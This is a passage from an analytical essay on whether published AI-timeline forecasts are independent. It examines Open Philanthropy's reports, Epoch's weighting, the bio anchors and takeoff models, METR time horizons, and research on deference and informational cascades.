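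Karnofsky disclosed directly below the table that many of the reports came from Open Philanthropy and that he was its co-chief executive. Outside experts had reviewed three of the six reports, and the report on the brain drew on more than 20 conversations with experts. The projection of the world economy and the study of past forecasts had no outside review, although much of the projection reappears in the explosive growth report, which economists reviewed.

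In 2022, Simon and Vasco acted as a red team for the essay, looking for weaknesses in its argument. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, they asked whether Karnofsky had read his sources correctly, whether his forecast was consistent with them, and whether those sources were the best available evidence. They broadly answered yes to all three. For the first two questions they studied only the expert survey, biological anchors and semi-informative priors, because the other six pieces didn't seem to give dates for transformative AI. They fitted curves to each source's probabilities for 2036 and 2100, then compared the curves with Karnofsky's forecast.

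This was a fairly loose check. The fitted curves gave chances of 11% to 42% by 2060, all lower than Karnofsky's 50%. Part of the gap arose because the curves were lower than the sources' own figures. The survey, for example, gave about 50% by 2060, but the curves for it gave 41% or 42%. Even so, a plain average of the three sources would be around 40% by 2060 and 57% by 2100, and Karnofsky's figures were higher for both years.

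He probably gave less weight to the semi-informative priors report, which implied only a 13% chance by 2060. His table lists that report as evidence about the burden of proof, separately from the two sources he used for probability estimates. Readers couldn't tell how much the report affected his answer, and Simon and Vasco recommended that he state the weight he gave each source.

The nine pieces seemed representative to the red team, but they didn't check whether other publications would have changed Karnofsky's conclusions. They also suggested checking whether language barriers had caused people to overlook research on timelines in China. Their exercise is decent evidence that Karnofsky used his sources fairly, but it didn't test whether the sources shared a mistake, because the red team took the sources' figures as given.

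Readers of that list were relying mostly on one organization, but it would be unfair to treat six out of nine as a sign of favoritism. Karnofsky argued that no field of experts on the question existed, and if few other people were writing detailed reports, an unbiased reviewer might have chosen much the same list.

Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular. He disagreed that people should wait for a mature field of experts before acting, because a consensus might come too late. He also thought that making the claims better known was the best way to attract people who could refute them, and he was prepared to run "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" to act when it mattered most. This may be a good argument for taking the possibility seriously, but it is not a reason to count the six reports as independent sources.

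### How Epoch weighted ten forecasts

Epoch's review is a better test than Karnofsky's because Epoch published its weights. The review's probabilities are what forecasters believed between 2021 and the start of 2023, and many of those forecasters have since moved to earlier dates.

Eight Epoch AI staff members weighted the five models and the five judgments separately. For each model, they estimated how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. For each judgment, they estimated how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem, meaning that events the forecaster calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. Epoch AI then scaled each person's weights to add up to 1 and averaged them across the eight.

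| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Weight | Open Philanthropy author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | Yes |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 | Yes |
| Phase transitions | 8% | 0.16 | No |
| Insights-based model | 8% | 0.03 | No |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 | No |
| **Judgments** | | | |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 0.40 | No |
| Metaculus | 63% | 0.23 | No |
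| Ajeya Cotra | 60% | 0.17 | Yes |
| Holden Karnofsky | 44% | 0.12 | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey | 40% | 0.08 | No |

Reports written at Open Philanthropy received 0.78 of the model weight, and the personal forecasts of its staff received 0.29 of the judgment weight. The phase transitions model builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson, so one critic's ideas had some influence on the result.

The eight staff members' weights on biological anchors ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. Depending on whose weights are used, the models give a chance of TAI by 2050 of about 16% to about 41%. But all eight gave Open Philanthropy's two reports most of the model weight, between 57% and 92%. They disagreed far more about which of the two to trust than about whether to rely on other models.

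Epoch AI noticed that those of its staff who gave more weight to biological anchors also tended to give more to Cotra's personal forecast, which she had derived from an updated version of the same model. The person who gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 gave Cotra's forecast 0.47, the highest weight it received from anyone. Karnofsky's forecast also drew on several of the models, so combining Epoch's model average with its judgment average would count some of the same work twice.

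Epoch's staff gave the AI Impacts survey the lowest judgment weight, even though its 738 respondents probably had the fewest ties to the network of all the forecasters. They did so because they disagreed about how good the method was and because only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted had replied.

### What the five judgments are worth

Neither of the next two calculations is Epoch's own. Both are simple arithmetic on the numbers in the table.

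The first applies the effective-number formula for weighted forecasts to the five judgments, whose squared weights add up to 0.26. If the judgments' errors were uncorrelated, together they would carry as much information as 3.8 equally weighted independent forecasts. That number would fall to 1.6 at an error correlation of 0.5 and to 1.2 at 0.8.

Correlation among the five forecasts affects their effective number much more than the choice of weights does. At a correlation of 0.5, equal weights would raise that number only from 1.6 to 1.7. Treating Cotra and Karnofsky, who were colleagues, as a single forecaster would lower it from 3.8 to 3.3 at zero correlation, whereas a correlation of 0.5 across all five forecasts lowers it from 3.8 to 1.6.

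The formula is only a guide here, because nobody has measured these forecasters' accuracy or how their errors correlate, and because Epoch averaged odds instead of estimates. But five judgments clustered around the middle of the century should probably count as about two opinions, unless there is good evidence that the forecasters' errors had little in common.

### Taking out Open Philanthropy's authors

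The second calculation removes everything that Open Philanthropy's staff wrote and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.

The weighted average of the models' probabilities gives about a 29% chance of TAI by 2050. (Epoch's published figure is 27%, because it fitted a smooth curve to each model before averaging.) Without the two Open Philanthropy reports, the chance falls to about 10%.

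Of Open Philanthropy's two reports, biological anchors (47%) moved the average towards earlier dates and semi-informative priors (11%) moved it towards later ones. Removing only biological anchors lowers the average to about 11%, nearly the same as removing both, so that report accounts for the whole fall when both are removed. Removing only semi-informative priors raises the average to about 36%. Cotra and Davidson reached different answers despite having the same employer and funder.

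The 10% isn't a better forecast either. Almost three-quarters of the rescaled weight goes to the phase transitions model, to which Epoch's staff had originally given only 0.16. They had given the other two just 0.03 each. Epoch said it gave whole brain emulation a low weight partly because its projections of computing power hadn't come true. The calculation mainly shows that Epoch's staff found almost nothing convincing besides Open Philanthropy's two reports, which strongly supports the claim that the published models came mostly from one place.

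Removing the staff's personal forecasts from the judgments has very little effect. Epoch combined these by turning each probability into odds and taking a weighted geometric mean, a kind of average that multiplies numbers instead of adding them. All five together give odds of about 1.34 to 1, or 57% by 2050. Without Cotra and Karnofsky the odds are about 1.43 to 1, or 59%. Cotra was slightly above the group and Karnofsky well below it, so taking both out nudges the answer upwards. (Karnofsky gave no figure for 2050, and his 44% comes from a curve that Epoch fitted to his estimates for 2060 and 2100.)

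This shows that including Open Philanthropy's staff hardly changed the average, but it doesn't show whether they influenced the other forecasters. If the Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasters had never heard of Cotra's work and had reached similar dates on their own, removing her forecast would change almost nothing. The same would be true if they had all read her report and adopted its answer, because their forecasts would still contain it. The calculation therefore can't be used to test whether the remaining forecasters were independent.

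### What readers noticed

Some readers raised this problem in comments on Epoch's review. One asked Epoch to account for how much the methods influenced one another. This reader pointed out that Karnofsky and Cotra talked to each other a lot, that Metaculus and Samotsvety already took the biological anchors model into account, and that Cotra had used her own judgment to weight the approaches inside that model. The reader saw a "severe echo chamber effect" within most of the forecasts, and so gave much more weight to methods that use a full outside view, such as the semi-informative priors.

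This reader was worried about people who reason in the same way and talk to each other. The funder can't have been the main concern, because the semi-informative priors report was itself an Open Philanthropy product. The criticism was fair, but "echo chamber" is probably too strong a term. Strictly, it describes a group whose members learn to distrust outsiders, and the reader gave evidence only that the forecasters influenced one another.

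Another reader wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were. This reader thought the split between models and judgments helped, but that the Metaculus forecast presumably incorporated the other approaches. Somebody else asked what financial markets or technology investors expected, which would have brought in forecasters from well outside the network. The reply was that a quick look at the literature had found no investor forecasts that were easy to quantify.

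At least one comment led to a correction. Epoch had entered Karnofsky's "more than 10%" by 2036 as exactly 10%, and a reader objected that this would make the fitted curve too low. Epoch then dropped that figure and fitted the curve to the other two. The complaint about influence was much harder to act on. Epoch would have had to estimate how much each forecaster had relied on the others, and its published weights measure only trustworthiness.

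### 80,000 Hours in 2025

Todd's review for 80,000 Hours took no forecasts from Open Philanthropy's reports. He compared five groups by the year by which each gave a 25% chance of AGI. That year was 2026 for the leaders of AI companies, 2027 for the Metaculus forecasters, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for AI researchers in the 2023 survey, and 2047 for the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The definitions of AGI varied, and the company leaders' definition was unclear.

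The network was less directly involved in this evidence than in the earlier reviews. AI Impacts ran the survey of researchers, but most respondents, like most of the tournament's superforecasters, presumably had nothing to do with the network. Metaculus is open to the public, although Open Philanthropy had paid for much of its development. Open Philanthropy had also commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023). Samotsvety has the closest ties of the four. The company leaders aren't entirely separate either, since they presumably include Amodei, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016.

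Four of the five groups belong to the network if we count the organizations that made or collected the forecasts, but the network's share is much smaller if we count the forecasters themselves. The case for shared errors then has to rest on what the forecasters had read and assumed.

80,000 Hours acknowledged that Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI, and that Samotsvety's members are more likely than other superforecasters to think AI is a big deal. Todd also disclosed Lifland's work on *AI 2027*. He put some weight on all five groups and concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility, but that many experts expected it to take much longer.

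He was less even-handed about the superforecasters elsewhere. In a reply to a reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, the author, apparently Todd, wrote that he didn't put much weight on their estimates because they made them before ChatGPT, had been very wrong about computing power, didn't seem to know much about AI, and were skilled at forecasting near-term political events. These reasons are sensible, but they mean that he gives little weight to the group with by far the latest date and few ties to the network, much as Epoch had given little weight to the AI Impacts survey.

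Discounting both groups could be a bias towards familiar people or a fair response to a poor record. The record does give some support for discounting them. In 2022, the surveyed researchers expected that AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027, but Todd judges that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. A reviewer who had given these outsiders more weight only for the sake of independence would have reached later dates and relied on forecasters who had already missed important developments.

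## Assumptions and data that the models share

We can test the complaint's claim that the network's models share assumptions by comparing their equations and numbers. Several models of the early 2020s took their structure from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, or "bio anchors". More recent models have taken much of their data from METR's measurements of AI agents.

### How bio anchors arrives at a date

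Cotra asked when an AI project could first afford to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model that would amount to TAI once many copies of it were running. She measured training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. The calculation, as Epoch AI explains it in a guide to the report, has four inputs:

1. The training requirement. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six guesses, the "anchors", at how much computation it takes to produce one using 2020's methods.
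2. Algorithmic progress. Better methods get the same result from less computation. Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
3. Hardware prices. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
4. Spending. After a rapid increase up to 2025, the largest training budget doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

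| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with brain-like processing power and as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
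| Long horizon | A brain-like network that may wait decades for feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of her probability to every anchor being far too low. She thought the biggest uncertainty was the horizon, which is roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

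Dividing a year's training budget by that year's price of computation gives the largest training run anyone could afford. The chance of TAI by that year is the probability Cotra assigns to TAI requiring no more computation than that run. This gives about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

A rough version of the model calculates how long computation must grow to reach a given anchor. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is about 300 billion times larger. If the effective computation available (raw computation multiplied by gains in efficiency) grows 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes 21 years; at 10.7-fold a year, it takes 11. Cotra's own median was later than either because she expected growth to slow and gave some weight to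 much larger requirements.

In this calculation, a mistake about the growth rate matters more than one about the requirement, because it changes the date for every anchor at once. At the slower rate, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only about five years.

### One mistake in two models

The two growth rates in that example come from real estimates. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra and Tom Davidson expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch's later figures put it at 10.7-fold. Their estimates for spending and hardware prices were close to Epoch's. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year and Epoch put at 200%.

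Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a single paper, by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They retrained six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The 2019 system needed about 1/44 as much as AlexNet, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative models because researchers can't yet aim directly at one, as they can with a narrow benchmark.

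Halving every 16 months means progress of about 68% a year, so Cotra's estimate would have been far below 200% even if she had used the paper's figure unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, the paper accounts for about two-thirds of the gap and her own adjustment for the rest. Alexander thinks the paper misled her because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that progress looks up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

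Ajeya Cotra wrote in her report that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main input. When she posted *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she added that her numbers were still changing and asked people not to circulate the key graphs widely because the conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in January 2023, had the same weakness. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how it works. Davidson took the training requirement from the bio anchors method and added a feedback loop. He split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective computation it would take to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, so the remaining tasks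 are automated sooner.

According to Alexander, adding the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043, though the AI Futures Project gives Davidson's original date as 2040. In 2025, John Crox re-ran Davidson's model with Epoch's figures and got 2030. Using 2043 as Davidson's date, the missing feedback loop made the bio anchors forecast about 10 years later, and the outdated growth figures made Davidson's about 13 years later.

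Effective computation grew faster than Cotra and Davidson expected. Their underestimate is the clearest known case of a shared input pushing two of the network's models in the same direction, and it supports the critics who say the dates were too late. It doesn't show that AGI will arrive in 2030, because a model with the right growth rate can still be wrong about how much computation AGI requires.

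The same paper also shaped a question put to forecasters outside the network. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how much training efficiency on image recognition would have improved over AlexNet by 2024 and 2030, which is the measure Hernandez and Brown used. Several teams extended the 44-fold trend. Others expected it to slow down, partly because nobody was submitting new results to the public leaderboard. The superforecasters' answers implied growth of about 23% to 58% a year, which was also too low.

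### What later models kept

Epoch AI published its Direct Approach model in May 2023. Epoch described the work as "most similar to" Cotra's and kept her four-part layout of spending, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement. Instead of her comparison with the brain, it used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computation used to train a model and its performance. With Epoch's default inputs, the median forecast was 2036.

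Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' answers on spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch's Direct Approach, and its median forecast moved from 2036 to 2065. Spending made the most difference. Epoch projected that the largest training budget would grow by 34% to 91% a year, whereas the superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11%. The institute did the same with Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, and the median moved from 2050 to around 2090.

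Both dates moved later by decades, so whether these two models agree depends heavily on a few growth rates. Their shared structure matters even more to anyone who doubts it. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the Direct Approach gave a 53% chance of TAI by 2070, but when the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median was 3.75%. Part of this gap comes from the definition, since the institute asked about a year in which the world economy grows more than 15%, which might come well after somebody trains the first capable system. But the superforecasters evidently also didn't accept both models' assumption that enough computation would be sufficient for TAI.

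Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, also started from Cotra's model. In a comment on her draft, he called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and compared it to a climate model. He argued that everyone should base their timelines on variations of it, extended to cover whatever they thought it left out, rather than average its answer with answers from other methods.

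He recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet around that time, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. He said so in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), where he also agreed that his later work builds on hers. Another commenter thought that it obviously doesn't. Both views have some merit, because the AI Futures Project, like Cotra, models effective computation rising to a threshold, but it no longer derives that threshold from the brain.

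One reply to Kokotajlo was that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people must be choosing a date by intuition and then finding inputs to fit. He answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. The 20-year gap is mildly reassuring about independence because it shows that people who use the same spreadsheet can disagree about its inputs. They would still share any mistake in its structure.

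### The same funder with another method

Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors also came from Open Philanthropy, but it has almost nothing in common with bio anchors. He treated the history of AI research as a series of failed attempts and asked how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed n times and never succeeded, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1 / (n + 2). For the very first try this gives one half, which is absurd for building a thinking machine in 1956. The simplest generalization lets you choose the first-try probability, p, and gives

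1 / (n + 1/p)

If each calendar year counts as one attempt, attempts began in 1956, and the first had a 1 in 300 chance of success, then after 64 failures the chance for 2020 is 1 in 364. The chance of at least one success in the following 16 years is about 4%, and it takes 363 years to reach 50%. If the first attempt instead had a 1 in 2 chance, as in Laplace's original rule, it would reach 50% around 2085. These numbers are only an illustration. Davidson combined many versions of the rule, including some that count attempts by research effort instead of calendar years. In Epoch AI's summary, his method gives a 20% chance by 2100.

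| Model | Role of computation | Algorithmic progress | Growth in spending | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio anchors (2020) | Main driver, with a requirement based on the brain and evolution | Requirement halves every 2–3 years | Doubles every 2 years after 2025, up to a cap | A model with the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2052 |
| Takeoff model (2023) | Main driver, with bio anchors' method for the requirement | About 30% a year, then faster as AI does research | Close to Epoch's later figure | AI that can do all tasks | 2040 or 2043 |
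| Direct Approach (2023) | Main driver, with a requirement from scaling laws | About 60% to 350% a year | 34% to 91% a year | Human-level performance on a transformative task | 2036 |
| Semi-informative priors (2021) | One possible way to count attempts | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | TAI | After 2100 |

Bio anchors and semi-informative priors, which pulled Epoch's average in opposite directions, have medians at least 50 years apart. Bio anchors and the Direct Approach are only 16 years apart, even though they came from different organizations and Epoch had newer data for the Direct Approach. Davidson wrote semi-informative priors and the takeoff model for the same employer, but they differ by at least 60 years because he used a different method for each. Grouping the forecasts by funder would make those two models near-duplicates and the Direct Approach independent. Grouping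 them by method gives nearly the opposite result and fits the numbers better.

Shared advisers are harder to trace. Cotra relied on Paul Christiano's reading of an older study of algorithmic progress by Katja Grace rather than examining the study in detail herself. Epoch thanked Cotra for detailed feedback on its guide to her report, and Hadshar thanked Epoch's staff for feedback on the comparison with the tournament. Such help makes the details more accurate, but it also means that the people best placed to notice a shared mistake had often worked with the model's author.

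### METR's time horizons

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate from METR's tests of AI agents, a more direct basis than the brain. METR gives the agents tasks that it has also timed people doing, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. The AI is usually several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

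METR fits a curve to each model's results on about 230 tasks:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), so small changes in the fitted β can change the 80% horizon a great deal. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours if β were 1, but 45 minutes if β were 0.5.

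The timelines model behind *AI 2027* extended the trend in these horizons to the point where AI becomes a "superhuman coder", which can do an AI company's programming much faster than its best staff. Its other inputs included the length of task a superhuman coder must handle, how much AI would speed up research along the way, and whether each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last. With every input at its median, the model gave January 2027 if doublings speed up and September 2028 if they don't.

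The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model still uses METR's trend for the period up to full automation of coding. Its median for a superhuman coder was December 2031, about five years later than the earlier model's January 2027. Roughly two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before that point, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in computing and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the computing power that experiments need. Updated estimates of other inputs added the last year, including 0.6 years from horizons growing more slowly than expected.

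One group moved its forecast date by five years while using the same METR series throughout, mostly because it changed its other assumptions. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that anyone who uses METR's data will arrive at METR's date.

Kokotajlo was still "quite nervous" about depending heavily on one trend. With his inputs, the new model gave a date of 2029 for full automation of coding, or 2034 if horizons grow at a steady exponential rate. He also didn't know how long a horizon would be enough, and suggested it might be anything from one month to 100 years. That range spans about ten doublings, which would take about three and a half years if horizons double every four months, or six years if they double every seven.

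### An error that reached every user

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its procedure had penalised steep curves, which made all of them a little too flat (METR, 2026). The most capable models pass most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and makes their horizons look longer. For weak models, which fail most of the tasks, it has the opposite effect. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The old figures had therefore overstated both how capable the newest models were and how quickly AI was improving.

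Anyone who had used the published numbers had this mistake too, including the AI Futures Project in both of its 2025 models.

It probably had little effect on the forecast dates. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five or six weeks at one doubling every four months. The cut also makes the trend slightly less steep. If the whole cut built up over the last two years of data, a forecast that needs ten more doublings would move back by about four months. By comparison, outdated growth figures had added 13 years to Davidson's model.

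The correction would tend to move forecasts in different directions. The flattened curves had generally made 80% horizons too short, so fixing them would tend to make the AI Futures Project's dates, which are based on 80% horizons, slightly earlier. Forecasts that use 50% horizons would tend to move slightly later. This error would therefore have made the forecasts disagree a little, whereas a shared error usually makes forecasts wrong in the same direction.

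METR also listed larger uncertainties that it hasn't been able to remove. The choice of tasks alone can often double or halve a horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer at the time, had a horizon of 12 hours on the full set and about seven on the tasks METR keeps private. When METR altered the data so that Opus passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, because a few odd failures on easy tasks no longer distorted the fitted curve. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried gave recent models shorter 50% horizons, so the remaining errors may well be in one direction.

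The longest tasks are the weakest part of the data and have the most influence on forecasts. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors complained that many people overstate the measurements' precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

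The series may also stop being useful when forecasters most want it. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kokotajlo had worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to time. If that happens, everyone who extrapolates from the series will lose new data at the same time and have to guess whether the trend is continuing, slowing down or speeding up.

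### Using the best input there is

Defenders of bio anchors and METR's trend say that nobody has anything better. One AI safety researcher, replying to Yudkowsky, said that bio anchors was flawed but better than any other way of predicting timelines that people have tried, and that it and METR's work influence his views most. Kokotajlo considers METR's trend the best single source of evidence. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's model but still found it useful for setting rough limits.

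Another commenter argued that a model can be "the best we have", in the sense of being the clearest and most detailed hypothesis available, and still be unlikely to be right, in which case it should hardly change anyone's probabilities. The researcher replied that he gave bio anchors a "medium" chance of being a good general framework, and that it should influence people's forecasts more than their raw sense of how close AGI feels.

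He is right about a single forecaster, who should use the best evidence available, since choosing a worse source just to be different would make the forecast less accurate. But if ten forecasters all follow that advice, a reader who combines their forecasts has to give them less weight than ten independent ones. If everyone had followed Kokotajlo's old suggestion to use a variation on Cotra's model, the reader would have had to give them even less.

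How much to discount agreement among the forecasts depends on what they share. Errors in METR's time-horizon measurements matter fairly little, because even a twofold error shifts a forecast by only one doubling, or a few months. Shared growth rates for computing and algorithms matter much more, as does the shared assumption that progress on software tasks will carry over to all other work. METR warns against this assumption because its tasks are cleaner than most real work and it expects time horizons to vary enormously across other kinds of work.

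The AI Futures Project also gives a little weight to the revenue of the leading AI companies, a very crude source whose errors partly have different causes from those of the other sources. At the end of 2025 this revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The calculation doesn't use FLOP, comparisons with the brain or task lengths, and it happens to give nearly the same date as the new model. Kokotajlo would prefer to use regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, but there isn't yet a series long enough to extrapolate. Revenue isn't fully independent of the other evidence, because companies earn more as their models improve, and they improve the models by spending more on computing. A halt in that spending would probably slow the growth of both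 revenue and METR's task lengths at about the same time.

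## Forecasters who defer to one another

Forecasters who share no model or data can still depend on each other if they defer to one another. Deferring means moving your estimate towards someone else's because they hold it, without checking their reasons. If that person is wrong, you take on part of their error.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, an October 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that few people who quote a timeline have worked one out themselves, and that everything the community knew about the subject might come from about ten people. If people then treated one another's dates as new evidence, they would all become too confident.

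### Independent impressions

Forum users distinguish an independent impression from an all-things-considered view. Your independent impression is the date you would give if you ignored what other people believe. It can draw on their arguments if you have judged those arguments yourself. Your all-things-considered view also takes into account who believes what and how much you trust them.

Suppose you put your own numbers into the bio anchors model and get 2030, but you settle on 2037 because Cotra, who has spent far longer on the question, says 2040. Your independent impression is 2030 and your all-things-considered view is 2037. If you publish only the second, a reader who has already counted Cotra's forecast will count part of it again.

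One reader of the post pointed out that people often defer while believing they are weighing reasons. For example, someone you respect tells you AGI is ten years away and gives technical arguments, which you accept largely because of who made them. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. Another reader admitted to having deferred in this way many times.

### How a cascade starts

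*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyzes an extreme form of dependence called an informational cascade. A cascade starts when people who have seen others' choices do best to copy them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

Suppose forecasters announce, one after another, whether they think AGI will arrive before 2040. Both answers are equally likely at the start. Each forecaster has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each also hears the earlier announcements, but not the evidence behind them.

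1. The first forecaster's evidence points to "before", so she says "before".
2. The second forecaster's evidence agrees, so he says "before" too. If it had disagreed, the two pieces of evidence would have cancelled out and he would have tossed a coin.
3. The third forecaster's evidence points to "after". The two announcements favor "before" by about 3 to 1, allowing for the chance that the second was a coin toss. Her own evidence reduces the odds to about 1.3 to 1, which still leaves "before" at 57%, so she says "before".
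4. The fourth forecaster realizes that the third would have said "before" in any case, so her announcement tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also says "before", as does everyone after him.

A hundred such announcements justify only 75% confidence, the same as the first two. A reader who took just ten of them for independent evidence would calculate odds of almost 4,800 to 1. If each person's evidence is right with probability p, the chance that a long line of forecasters ends up copying the right answer is

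p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If each forecaster's own evidence has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer, forecasters who defer to one another will all settle on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. If a hundred forecasters instead each announced what their own evidence suggested, the majority would almost never be wrong.

None of the forecasters reasoned badly. The third gave the answer most likely to be right, but her announcement did not reveal her evidence to the others. If the forecasters had shared their evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence would have changed the group's mind.

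Cascades are also fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that they rest on so little evidence that a public announcement can break one, even if the announcement is weaker than one person's private evidence. The rapid revisions after ChatGPT's release would fit a cascade breaking, but they would fit equally well if each forecaster had responded sensibly to important news.

Timeline forecasts differ from this example because forecasters publish probabilities, which reveal more than a yes or a no. After hearing a first forecast of 70%, a second forecaster whose evidence agrees would say 84% and one whose evidence disagrees would say 50%, so anyone could work out the second forecaster's evidence from the number. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge that when people can choose from a continuous range, their choices generally converge on the right one.

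Readers can recover the evidence behind a forecast only if they know how the forecaster arrived at the number. A median of 2040 may come from a year's work or from repeating a colleague's date. Double counting is therefore quite likely in AI timelines, though a strict cascade is unlikely.

### Experiments on seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see each other's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, the students saw nothing new on two questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's individual answers on the remaining two. The researchers paid for accuracy and offered no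 reward for agreeing.

Seeing other answers greatly narrowed the spread of estimates but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the range, so enclosing it took about one more estimate on each side of the middle than in groups that saw no other answers. Yet the students who had seen other answers became more confident.

That sounds entirely bad, but an identity in the same paper complicates it:

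average individual error = error of the group's average + spread

All three terms are averages of squared distances. If the spread falls and the group's average stays as wrong as before, individuals must have become more accurate on average. Suppose AGI arrives in 2050 and three forecasters say 2035, 2045 and 2055. Their average is five years early. Each then moves halfway towards the average, giving 2040, 2045 and 2050. The average is still five years early, but the typical individual error falls from about 9.6 years to 6.5. Someone who reads all three forecasts now sees a range half as wide, with the true date at its edge.

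*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data that found this improvement in individual accuracy. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's accuracy. He and his colleagues ran a larger online experiment with 1,360 people, most of them in networks of 40. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the spread of answers fell by 43%, but the average individual error fell by 23% and the error of the group's median by 12%. People whose first answers were far off tended to revise more, which pulled the group towards the truth.

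In other networks, one person had far more contacts than anyone else, and the group's average moved toward that person's estimate. This made the average more accurate when the estimate lay in the direction of the truth and less accurate when it didn't.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the Zurich one. They found that even concentrated influence tended to help when a few first estimates were extremely high, because it kept those estimates from pulling up the average. When first estimates weren't skewed in this way, equal influence worked better.

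Timelines have a long tail, since some forecasters give dates centuries away, but reviewers can limit the effect of extreme forecasts by using medians or averaging odds, without forecasters needing to defer. The experiments also started with a round of independent answers, which many AI forecasters may never have given, because they had probably read a well-known report before they first chose a date.

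### Whom people say they defer to

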